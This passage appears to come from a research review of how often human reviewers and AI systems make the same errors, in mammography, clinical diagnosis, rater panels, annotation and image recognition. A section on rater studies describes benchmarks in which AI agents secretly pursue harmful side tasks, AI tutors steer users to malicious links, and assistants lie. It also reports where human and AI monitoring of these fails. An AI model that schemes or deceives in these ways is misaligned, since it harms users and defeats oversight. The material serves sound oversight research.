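| Obvious signs | 8 | 5 |
| Subtle signs | 10 | 5 |
| Vague signs that did not justify a recall | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing that justified a recall | 19 | 1 |

By this count, 39% of the interval cancers showed at least subtle signs, but only 17% showed obvious ones. Doctors diagnosed 17 of the 19 cancers in the bottom row more than a year after screening. Moshina and colleagues think most of these were fast-growing tumours that could not have been seen earlier.

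Reviewers who know where a cancer is have the benefit of hindsight. To avoid this, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, mixed mammograms from 119 Swiss interval cancers with 90 normal ones and did not tell the three reviewers which were which. The reviewers would have investigated 37 of the cancers (31%). British figures are lower. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (2026) reports that 13% of the interval cancers in one group of patients were judged in retrospect to have been missed, compared with about 20% in the national programme.

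The AI in the Swiss study gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the cancers that reviewers could see and to 13% of those they could not. According to the reference figures that Subelack and colleagues cite, the AI also gives such scores to 13% of women without breast cancer, so on this measure it was no better than chance at picking out the cancers reviewers could not see. Subelack and colleagues still take its high scores for some of these cancers as a sign that the AI can add to what people see. But the study had no information on where the tumours were, so the AI may have been responding to something else in the image.

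There is better evidence that AI can sometimes find what radiologists cannot. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (2024) examined 120 interval cancers to which an AI had given its highest score. In 37 (31%), the AI had marked the right place although radiologists saw nothing there even in retrospect. Because the sample contained only cancers with the highest score, it doesn't show how many cancers invisible to radiologists the AI also missed. A later version of the same AI marked only one of 19 such cancers in the tomosynthesis study.

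Results can be much worse in groups of women whose mammograms are hard to read. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) covered women who had had breast surgery or who had metal clips marking a biopsy site. The AI correctly located three of their 18 interval cancers. Doctors had found nine of the 18 with magnetic resonance imaging and eight by touch, which suggests that many were hard to see on a mammogram.

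The overlap seems unlikely to disappear if we leave out the invisible cancers. For that to happen, the AI would have to flag visible interval cancers as often as it flagged the cancers that radiologists detected, which was 93% of the time in Norway. But the AI in the tomosynthesis study located 10 of the 18 most visible cancers, and the one in the Swiss study gave a high score to 19 of 37.

As a rough estimate, if 31% of the Norwegian interval cancers (about 560) were visible and the AI failed to flag half of them, radiologists would have missed about 9% of all visible cancers but 39% of the visible cancers that the AI missed. If the AI failed to flag only a quarter, the 39% would fall to 25%. These figures combine data from different countries and products, so they are only illustrative. On these figures, invisible tumours seem to account for much of the 72% miss rate but not for all of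 the overlap.

### AI as a third reader

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when radiologists act on an AI's flags, which studies of old mammograms cannot show. The study included 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. If either radiologist or the AI found it suspicious, it went to a conference where radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman.

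This process found 115 cancers. The two radiologists had flagged 105 of them and the AI 102, including 13 that only the radiologists flagged and 10 that only the AI flagged. The study had no follow-up period in which interval cancers could appear, so it didn't count cancers that all three readers missed. This is why the radiologists appear to have caught every cancer the AI missed.

The results for a single radiologist are more informative, because a colleague could find some of the cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed. The average radiologist missed about 27 of the 115 cancers, or just under a quarter. Of the 13 cancers the AI missed, the average radiologist missed four or five, or about a third, compared with the three expected if their errors were independent. This is weak evidence of overlap, and the true overlap is probably larger because the data exclude cancers that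 nobody found.

The AI and the radiologists also seemed to miss different kinds of cancer. The AI found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often distort the breast tissue without forming a clear lump, while the average radiologist found seven. But four of the 13 cancers the AI missed were triple-negative, and the radiologists found all four. Of the ten cancers that only the AI found, nine were invasive, all of a slow-growing type. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some cancers of this kind might never have caused harm.

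Adding the AI increased the number of cancers found by 9.5%. It also increased the number of mammograms sent to the conference from 1,403 to 2,264. The number of women recalled rose from 689 to 838, or about 15 more recalls for each extra cancer found.

The Swiss programme that Subelack and colleagues studied has since also added its AI as a third reader. Any mammogram that the AI scores above 55 now goes to a conference. This rule would have flagged 27 of the 119 past interval cancers, but radiologists had already discussed about half of those 27 at the time. Even a correct flag does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, because doctors had investigated 16 of the 119 cases further, in some cases with a biopsy, without finding the cancer.

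### Studies that found different errors

Some researchers have concluded that people and AI find different cases hard. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, gave 35 readers and an AI the same 30 mammograms. All showed specks of calcium, which are usually harmless but can indicate cancer. Ten of the women had cancer. The AI missed two of these cancers and most readers missed four, with only one in common. On the 20 mammograms without cancer, the AI was wrong on five and most readers were wrong on two, with none in common.

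The AI and the readers missed one cancer in common, which is about the 0.8 expected if their errors were independent. But this pilot study was too small to detect even strong overlap. If both of the AI's misses had been among the readers' four, the probability of that happening by chance would still have been 13%.

The comparison also classes each cancer as either found or missed. One of the AI's two misses counts as a cancer that people found because 63% of readers got it right, which is exactly their average for the ten cancers. More than half of the readers missed the other, so on average they did slightly worse on the AI's two misses than on the ten cancers as a whole. Lewis and colleagues also mention earlier work by their group in which AI systems and people had similar patterns of difficulty.

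van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked specifically for cancers on which people and AI had disagreed. They started from 1,829 mammograms that radiologists had read in earlier studies, and selected 15 cancers that an AI had missed and 11 that people had missed. The AI's misses were much smaller, with a median of 9 mm compared with 21 mm. van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people tended to overlook larger areas or to mistake the calcium in them for something harmless, while the AI noticed small lesions but scored them just too low.

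This is useful evidence that radiologists and the AI fail in different ways, but it can't be used to estimate how often they miss the same cancers. The study counted a cancer as an AI miss only if at least one radiologist had flagged it, so its design excluded cancers that the AI and all the radiologists missed. Because one radiologist's flag was enough, some of the AI's misses may have been cancers that most of the radiologists missed too.

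Fourteen other radiologists then read the 26 cancers, and their answers suggest that the ones the AI had missed were hard for people too. They saw no lesion in 29% of their readings of the AI's misses and 16% of their readings of the human misses. Their median estimate of the chance of cancer was 15% for the AI's misses and 30% for the human misses. However, the sample is lopsided, since 10 of the 11 human misses came from one hospital in Padua.

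Stronger evidence that radiologists and AI make different errors comes from X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. On 52 of those occasions, the AI had missed a fracture. The radiologists could therefore correct many of the AI's errors, but the 86 occasions include only disagreements, so they don't on their own show what share of its errors the radiologists would catch.

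### Diagnosis from written cases

Deciding whether a scan shows a fracture is usually a yes-or-no decision, but a diagnosis can be any of thousands of conditions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each case describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each containing one or more possible diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for every case. An answer counted as a failure if it did not include the correct diagnosis.

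Depending on the model, the AI omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. The next table shows how often physicians omitted it.

| | All cases | Cases where a model omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 49% | 62–70% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% | 35–45% |

These figures imply that the model with the fewest omissions and an individual physician both omitted the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their omissions were independent. When five physicians combined had omitted the diagnosis, the models also omitted it 68% to 83% of the time.

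Some of these joint errors may result from how the study scored answers. Zöller and colleagues used software to match each answer to an entry in a medical dictionary, and counted it as correct only if the official diagnosis matched the same entry. If a physician and a model both gave a slightly broader diagnosis than the official one, the study would record a joint error. The physicians' 49% may also overstate the gaps in their knowledge, because they could submit as few as one diagnosis while the models always gave five.

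Despite the overlap in errors, groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Combining them helped partly because physicians still supplied the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a model omitted it, though this was below the 51% expected if their errors were independent.

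The other reason is that wrong answers scatter. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, and two models did so more often. Zöller and colleagues combined the lists with a scoring rule that gives one point to the diagnosis at the top of a list, half a point to the next, a third of a point to the one after that, and so on. (They also gave more weight to more accurate sources.)

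Suppose a model ranks the right diagnosis third and two physicians each rank it second. If all three lists have equal weight and each diagnosis scores one divided by its rank, the right diagnosis gets 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2, or about 1.3 points. If each list starts with a wrong diagnosis that the others don't include, those diagnoses get only one point each. The group then ranks the right diagnosis first, although none of its members did. This doesn't work if all three put the same wrong diagnosis first, or if nobody lists the right one.

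Individual physicians, working without the model's list, could name a diagnosis missing from it only about a third of the time. That figure may not apply to ordinary practice. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, so the set probably included few very common, simple cases and few very difficult or rare ones.

The models also date from 2023 and early 2024. Current models are much more accurate and will omit fewer diagnoses, but we can't infer from that alone how many of their remaining omissions a physician would catch. Physicians missed 70% of the diagnoses omitted by the most complete model, the highest share for any of the five tested, compared with 62% for the least complete.

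## How often do raters and language models get the same questions wrong?

Paid raters with no specialist training do much of the checking of language models, judging whether an answer is true, a plan is safe or a message is deceptive. Two studies, one by Shi and colleagues and one by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026), had panels of raters answer the same questions as a model without seeing its answers. On the questions the model got wrong, the panels were right 37% of the time in Shi and colleagues' data and 29% in Xu and colleagues'. On all questions, they were right 62.5% and 50% of the time. Physicians did about as well on the diagnoses that models had omitted from written cases.

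### Two studies of paid raters

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on their 3,957 questions from 416 people, some of whom worked alone and some with help from a model. A panel's answer was the most common one among at least three people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the questions, slightly more than panels working alone. The panels were right on about 76% of the questions Sonnet answered correctly and about half that share of the questions it got wrong.

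A second model would have been a worse check on Sonnet than the human panels. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 64.9% right and the panels got 64.6%. Yet Gemini correctly answered only about 24% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 37% for the panels. The correlation between errors (phi) was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and models.

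Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and over 420 raters. They started with 1,886 questions, dropped a set of 300 on which the AI was almost always right, and used 40% of the rest to tune their methods. That left 952 for testing:

| | Panel right | Panel wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 390 | 266 | 656 |
| AI wrong | 85 | 211 | 296 |
| Total | 475 | 477 | 952 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the panel was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions (85 of 952). The catch rate, which counts only the questions the AI got wrong, is 29% (85 of 296). Phi is only 0.28, lower than in Shi and colleagues' data, but these panels were less accurate and so were right on fewer of the AI's errors.

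The raters may not have been entirely independent of AI even when they worked alone. Xu and colleagues let them search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely only on AI. Most of the instructions that Shi and colleagues examined did not say whether raters could search the web, and nobody recorded what they did. If some raters consulted a chatbot, that could explain part of the overlap in errors.

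### Hard subjects and hard questions

Combining several subjects can by itself make errors overlap, just as mixing hard and easy cases does. One of Xu and colleagues' sources is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Of 88 questions from it, the AI got 71 wrong and the panels got 77 wrong.

The accuracy figures that Shi and colleagues report for each dataset make it possible to separate the two effects. This table covers the test questions:

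| Task | Panel right, all questions | Sonnet's errors | Panel right on those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot carry out this task? (SafeAgentBench) | 85% | 111 | 46% |
| Factual questions that need a web search (FACTS) | 80% | 45 | 53% |
| True or false statements about cultures (CulturalBench) | 71% | 334 | 40% |
| Is this AI agent behaving suspiciously? (SHADE-Arena) | 61% | 33 | 52% |
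| Is this AI's message deceptive? (Liars' Bench) | 47% | 198 | 28% |
| Which of two AI replies did the user prefer? (Attune) | 46% | 192 | 36% |
| Puzzles, humour and ambiguous sentences (BBEH-Safety) | 40% | 121 | 22% |
| Bias and fairness questions drawn from law and medicine (Diff-Aware) | 38% | 9 | 44% |
| All | 65% | 1,043 | 37% |

In every dataset except Diff-Aware, where Sonnet made only nine errors, the panels did worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong than on the dataset as a whole. If the panels and Sonnet had failed independently within each dataset, the panels would have been right on about 60% of Sonnet's errors. So differences between datasets explain only about five points of the drop in panel accuracy from 65% overall to 37% on Sonnet's errors. The rest comes from individual questions within a dataset that were hard for both.

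Differences between subjects matter more in Xu and colleagues' data:

| Task | Panel right, all questions | AI's errors | Panel right on those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this AI tutor have a hidden aim? (Hidden Agenda) | 83% | 11 | 7 |
| Is this assistant promoting false answers? (Web of Lies) | 73% | 11 | 7 |
| Factual questions that need a web search (FACTS) | 69% | 24 | 11 |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 61% | 35 | 16 |
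| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44% | 28 | 9 |
| Is this AI agent behaving suspiciously? (SHADE-Arena) | 42% | 27 | 14 |
| Puzzles and other reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench) | 30% | 89 | 16 |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 13% | 71 | 5 |
| All | 50% | 296 | 85 |

If the panels' errors had been independent of the AI's within each task, the panels would have scored about 39% on the questions the AI got wrong. About half of the drop from 50% to 29% therefore comes from combining easy and hard subjects, and that half would not affect a reviewer who handles only one kind of document.

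### Deception

The three tasks about deception are the main exception. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get a user to click a suspicious link, run obscure code or find a researcher's email address. In Web of Lies, a dishonest assistant defends wrong answers. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary office job while secretly pursuing a harmful side task. The AI made 49 errors across these tasks. The panels got 28 of those questions right, compared with about 29 expected if human and AI errors were independent within each task.

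Xu and colleagues read the transcripts on which people and the AI disagreed. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when the tutor steered a conversation towards getting the researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links presented as teaching material. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI noticed incorrect amounts buried in routine work. These patterns are plausible but rest on few cases, since people and the AI disagreed on only 13 of the Hidden Agenda test questions.

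Raters without any insight can also have low error overlap with an AI. On a yes/no question, someone tossing a coin would be right on about half of the AI's errors. The SHADE-Arena panels were right on 14 of the AI's 27 errors, but wrong on 24 of the 37 transcripts that the AI judged correctly. Their overall accuracy was 42%, worse than chance. Letting them overrule the AI would have removed 14 errors and added 24.

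Some of the labels in SHADE-Arena are doubtful too. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its side task, so an agent that tried and failed counts as innocent. If a panel and the AI both notice the attempt, the study records a joint error, although both were arguably right. Shi and colleagues used the same benchmark and found a transcript where this seems to have happened. The raters appeared to have accepted a wrong answer from the AI, but the agent really had leaked data.

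On Liars' Bench, which asks whether an AI's final message is deceptive, Shi and colleagues' panels correctly answered only 28% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. Some of those correct answers came from a general difference in how suspicious people and Sonnet were. One part of the benchmark consists of reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips. Sonnet alone called 35 of these reports deceptive, and it was wrong about 31 of them. The panels alone called two deceptive. On the household robot tasks, the panels were more suspicious than Sonnet. Among tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the panels alone refused 63, of which 48 were unsafe, while Sonnet alone refused three.

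Disagreements this one-sided suggest that people and Sonnet used different thresholds, which may explain more of the disagreements than differences in what they noticed. If so, a developer might be able to get some of these corrections without human review by making Sonnet more cautious about household tasks and less suspicious of trading reports.

### When raters see the model's suggestions

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. Some raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. For others, Gemini split the task into smaller questions to work through and filled in its answers wherever it was confident.

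| Raters | Right on all questions | Right where the model was wrong | Right where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Shown three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Given smaller questions by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Overall accuracy changed by two points or less, but the panels correctly answered far fewer of the questions the model got wrong. Offering alternatives did not help much. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liars' Bench and 16% on Attune.

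In one Liars' Bench conversation, an assistant tells a user that people of their demographic are statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which implies that the user is male. When asked about the user's gender, the assistant says it has no information. All three raters who worked alone called this deceptive, but Sonnet was 95% confident that it was not. Sonnet's list of possible readings included the correct one, but two of the three raters who saw the list agreed with Sonnet's preferred answer.

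The size of the effect is uncertain because Shi and colleagues collected data for each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random. On some tasks, the version of the model that advised raters was also weaker than the one that answered alone. On FACTS, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it advised raters, and accuracy among those raters fell by 26 points.

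Xu and colleagues found a different pattern when they showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers. They did this only for the questions on which the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters had few correct answers to lose on these 76 questions, because they already got about four-fifths of them wrong when working alone.

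When the task was divided into smaller questions, the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception questions in the test set. In one conversation, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Choosing between the person and the model

In Shi and colleagues' data, always choosing correctly between the panel and Sonnet would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. They tried rules based on how confident each side was, across 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, these rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

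Some rules did slightly better than that. One used whichever gave more consistent answers, Sonnet or the unassisted panel, and raised accuracy across all the test questions from 67.0% to 67.9%. A rule that always chose correctly between the two would have added about 12 points.

Xu and colleagues' best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or four more right answers out of 952. They estimate the study's statistical power at 5.4%, meaning a study of this size would detect a real gain that small only about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible with no gain.

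People and the AI often find the same questions hard, which helps explain why these rules did so poorly. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.77 on questions where only the AI was right, 0.65 where only the panel was right, and 0.52 where both were wrong. A rule that sends the AI's least confident answers to people will therefore send them many questions that they also get wrong. In Xu and colleagues' main test, the rule sent people only nine of the 85 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. The AI's confidence averaged 0.70 on the other 76.

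Confidence was least useful on the deception tasks, where people could help the most. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right. Shi and colleagues saw something similar with unsafe household tasks. In 39 cases where the panel was right, Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule based on consistency kept the wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between people and the AI by subject instead of by confidence. They wrote instructions based on the patterns in Xu and colleagues' data, such as sending social manipulation to people and technical sabotage to the AI, and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them. This was about one point worse than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions improved accuracy on Liars' Bench by about five points and reduced it on CulturalBench by about seven. Patterns in which questions people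 and AIs get wrong may not carry over well from one set of questions to another.

### What the raters' results leave out

Both studies used questions that AI often gets wrong. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected a test of spotting hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8%. The AI got about a third of the questions wrong in both studies, so neither provides evidence about a model that errs on 1% of cases. Both also used small or mid-sized models instead of the strongest available.

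The raters were not specialists, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. But the figures are for panels, which did better than individual raters, and most organisations assign only one reviewer. In Xu and colleagues' data, individual raters were right on 43.5% of the questions, compared with 49.9% for panels. In Shi and colleagues' data on CulturalBench, individuals were right on 60% and panels on 71%.

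The reference answers are weakest on Attune, where the right answer is whichever reply the original user preferred. The raters did not see the earlier conversation, which may explain some of their apparent errors. For example, Sonnet and Gemini both rejected a reply because it mentioned a film for no obvious reason, but the user might well have mentioned the film earlier.

### Texts that divide human annotators

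Researchers also use people and language models to sort texts into categories, a task called annotation. There is often no certain correct answer to check their labels against, but researchers can still test whether models struggle with the texts that people disagree about.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked a yes/no question about each text, such as whether it concerned fiscal policy. Thirteen language models and the three researchers answered from the same written instructions, and the researchers did not discuss the texts with each other. They then set aside each researcher's label in turn and checked whether the other two agreed.

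In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models matched the third person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they disagreed. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. These drops are weaker evidence of shared errors than they appear, because the third person's label is hard to predict when the other two disagree. Even a model that never made mistakes might match it less often.

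Comparing the models with each other avoids that problem. In the seven studies with higher agreement, two models picked at random would give different labels about 8% of the time when all three people agreed, and 25% of the time when the people didn't. The other seven studies gave almost the same result. The models therefore disagreed more often on the texts that people disagreed on, although this doesn't measure how often a person and a model were both wrong.

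Nakamura and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements are not errors, because the text or the instructions allow more than one reading. They tested this by rewriting one study's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent models rose too, though two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. Unclear instructions affect both the reviewer and the AI, much like the confusing drug label in ISMP's guidance, and an organisation can fix them without changing either.

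Annotators and models sometimes both miss the right answer when there is one. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a review of 46 texts on which GPT-4o, o3-mini or both had disagreed with the annotators. Most of the disagreements were due to model errors, but a significant share were due to annotator errors. In a few cases, both were wrong and a third category was correct. The review covered only disagreements, so it would have missed any mistakes that the annotators and both models shared.

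Models do not always get the same questions wrong as people. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people and models on six chart-reading tests. The match between the questions that models failed and those that people found hard was much weaker than it could have been, given how consistent people's answers were.

### Image recognition

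Geirhos and colleagues found low error consistency between people and image-recognition programs, then published a benchmark in 2021 that has become a standard test. People see a distorted picture for a fifth of a second and choose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. Programs classify the same pictures.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compared several later programs on this benchmark:

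| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Imagen generates pictures, and some researchers thought that learning to do so had made its errors more like people's. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they removed fine detail from the pictures they gave OpenCLIP, its error consistency with people (its tendency to fail on the same pictures) rose above Imagen's, although its accuracy fell by six points. They attribute the rise to the limits of human sight, since people cannot make out fine detail in a brief glimpse either.

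These values would matter in review. If a person and a program are each wrong on 28% of pictures and their error consistency is 0.37, the person misses about 55% of the program's errors, compared with 28% if their errors were independent. At 0.43, the average between two people, the figure is 59%. These conversions are rough because the published values are averages over many kinds of distortion.

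*LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45 for recent programs on a newer set of distorted pictures. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), ten people judged how elements of an image group together, and error consistency between pairs of them ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with an average of 0.49. A second person can therefore be a fairly independent check or nearly a duplicate of the first, depending on who it is.

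Reviewers normally have more than a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues expect that people with more time would make fewer mistakes, and that a larger share of the remaining mistakes would be random lapses, which would not overlap with a program's errors, but they did not test this.

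## What happens when the reviewer sees the AI's answer first?

Most of the overlap between human and AI errors measured so far came from blind readings, in which the reviewer does not see the AI's answer. In those readings, both make errors on the same cases mainly because those cases are hard for both. Seeing the AI's answer first can add to these joint errors, because a reviewer may accept a wrong answer on a case they would have got right alone.

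Suppose that on a blind reading the reviewer would fail on a share m of the AI's errors. Seeing the AI's answer leads them to abandon the right answer on a share s of the rest. It can also help, because an odd answer may make them look again. Call r the share of their own failures that they avoid in this way. Then

conditional miss rate = m(1 − r) + s(1 − m)

Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss 40% of the AI's errors. If seeing the AI's answer first makes them miss 25% of the errors they would have caught alone, they miss 55% in total. If it also helps them catch 10% of the errors they would have missed alone, the total falls to 51%. Case difficulty determines the first rate, and the AI's influence determines the other two. A study in which every reviewer sees the AI's answer measures only the total, so it can't separate the effect of difficulty from the AI's influence.

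### How an answer changes the check

An AI's answer affects where the reviewer looks. Marks on a scan draw the eye to some areas and away from others. If an AI lists six obligations in a contract, a paralegal will probably check those six and may never look for a seventh.

The AI's answer can also sway an undecided reviewer. A radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow may decide it is harmless because the AI didn't mark it. If the shadow is a tumour, searching the scan more carefully wouldn't prevent the error, because the radiologist has already seen it.

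A reviewer who reaches the same answer as the AI may take the agreement as confirmation and stop there, even if their own impression came from the AI's answer. This kind of influence may explain why, in Shi and colleagues' data, raters' accuracy on the cases the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its suggestions.

### Wrong prompts in breast screening

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied an early program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. They chose 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many of the program's failures. Among the 30 patients with cancer, the program had marked the cancer in only 10, only other areas in 11, and nothing in nine. To separate the program's influence from the difficulty of the cases, they had 20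 readers judge the films with the program's marks and 19 others judge them without.

| What the program did | Cancers recalled by readers without prompts | Cancers recalled by readers with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

The middle column shows the shared difficulty, since those readers never saw the program's output yet recalled far fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked. The right-hand column adds the program's influence. For the unmarked cancers, m is 54% and the miss rate with prompts is 79%. If r is zero, s is about 54%, so readers with prompts missed more than half of the unmarked cancers that they would otherwise have recalled.

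Alberdi and colleagues classed six of the 30 cancers as probably invisible, based on the answers of six experienced readers who went back to the films knowing where each cancer was. Excluding those six, readers recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers without prompts and 33% with them, so s is still about 39%.

The two groups were made up of different readers, who were not randomly assigned. The group with prompts also recalled somewhat fewer of the cancers that the program had marked correctly, and fewer healthy patients, so they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. That would explain part of the difference, though the gap was by far the widest where the program had marked nothing. The absence of marks seems to have helped readers clear healthy patients. Readers with prompts correctly cleared 94% of the healthy patients whose films the program had not marked, compared with 88% for readers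 without prompts.

All the readers with prompts had used the program in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. Here it missed two-thirds, and the researchers did not tell them about the change. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same proportion as before, and five said its prompts had been more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

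### Who benefits from prompts?

In that earlier trial, 50 readers examined 180 mammograms twice, once with the program's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the results and found that opposite effects had cancelled out. They grouped the 60 cancers by how many readers missed them without the marks, and the readers by how well they told cancers from healthy breasts.

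| Cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, without prompts | 90% | 29% |
| 6 strongest readers, without prompts | 92% | 40% |
| The program alone | 82% | 27% |

The program's prompts raised the weaker readers' detection of easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 2.8). They lowered the strongest readers' detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), to about 26%, below what the weaker readers managed without help. The program marked only about a quarter of the difficult cancers, so a strong reader who had spotted one usually found no mark to support the decision.

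This result is tentative. The 14.5 points correspond to about 13 readings by six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects changed direction. Readers selected for doing well without prompts would also tend to do a little worse on any second attempt. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the drop, because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they found without prompts, but this is weak evidence against it.

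Both studies used the R2 ImageChecker M1000, a program from around 2000 that placed about two marks on the average patient's films. The studies are good evidence that wrong output can make experts perform worse, but the size of the effect may be quite different with current AI.

### A radiologist after an AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested a more recent product in Strasbourg. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either the AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then each read all 220 with these boxes on the screen, and could accept, reject or add to them. The researchers randomized whether the first reader was human or AI and whether the second reader knew which. With each breast counted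 separately, this gave 1,760 paired readings.

| First reading | Paired readings | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 (51%) |
| Found the cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The second reader was wrong in 233 of the 446 readings that followed a wrong first reading (52%) and in 68 of the 1,314 that followed a correct one (5%). These counts combine human and AI first readers. Strigini and colleagues call the difference between the two rates t(x), which is 0.47 here.

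How much of this is influence remains unknown, because every second reader saw the first reading. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, people who never saw the program's marks did much worse on the cancers it had missed, so difficulty could account for a good deal of the 0.47. The counts also don't quite match the rest of the paper. The first readings in the table were right 75% of the time, but the AI alone was right on 74.0% of breasts and the five radiologists on 84.5%, which should average about 79%.

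The experiment is more informative about whether second readers treat an AI differently from a colleague. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI (odds ratio 2.14, confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). The odds were also higher when the second reader knew who had read first (odds ratio 1.58). When the AI read first, second readers who knew this corrected an error in 84 of 440 readings (19.1%), compared with 60 of 440 (13.6%) for those who did not.

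Most of these extra corrections were of false alarms, which the AI raised more often than the radiologists did. Second readers recognised some more easily than others, rejecting 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. A harmless mass can also look suspicious to a radiologist, so this is the pattern we would expect if the AI and radiologists find the same cases difficult.

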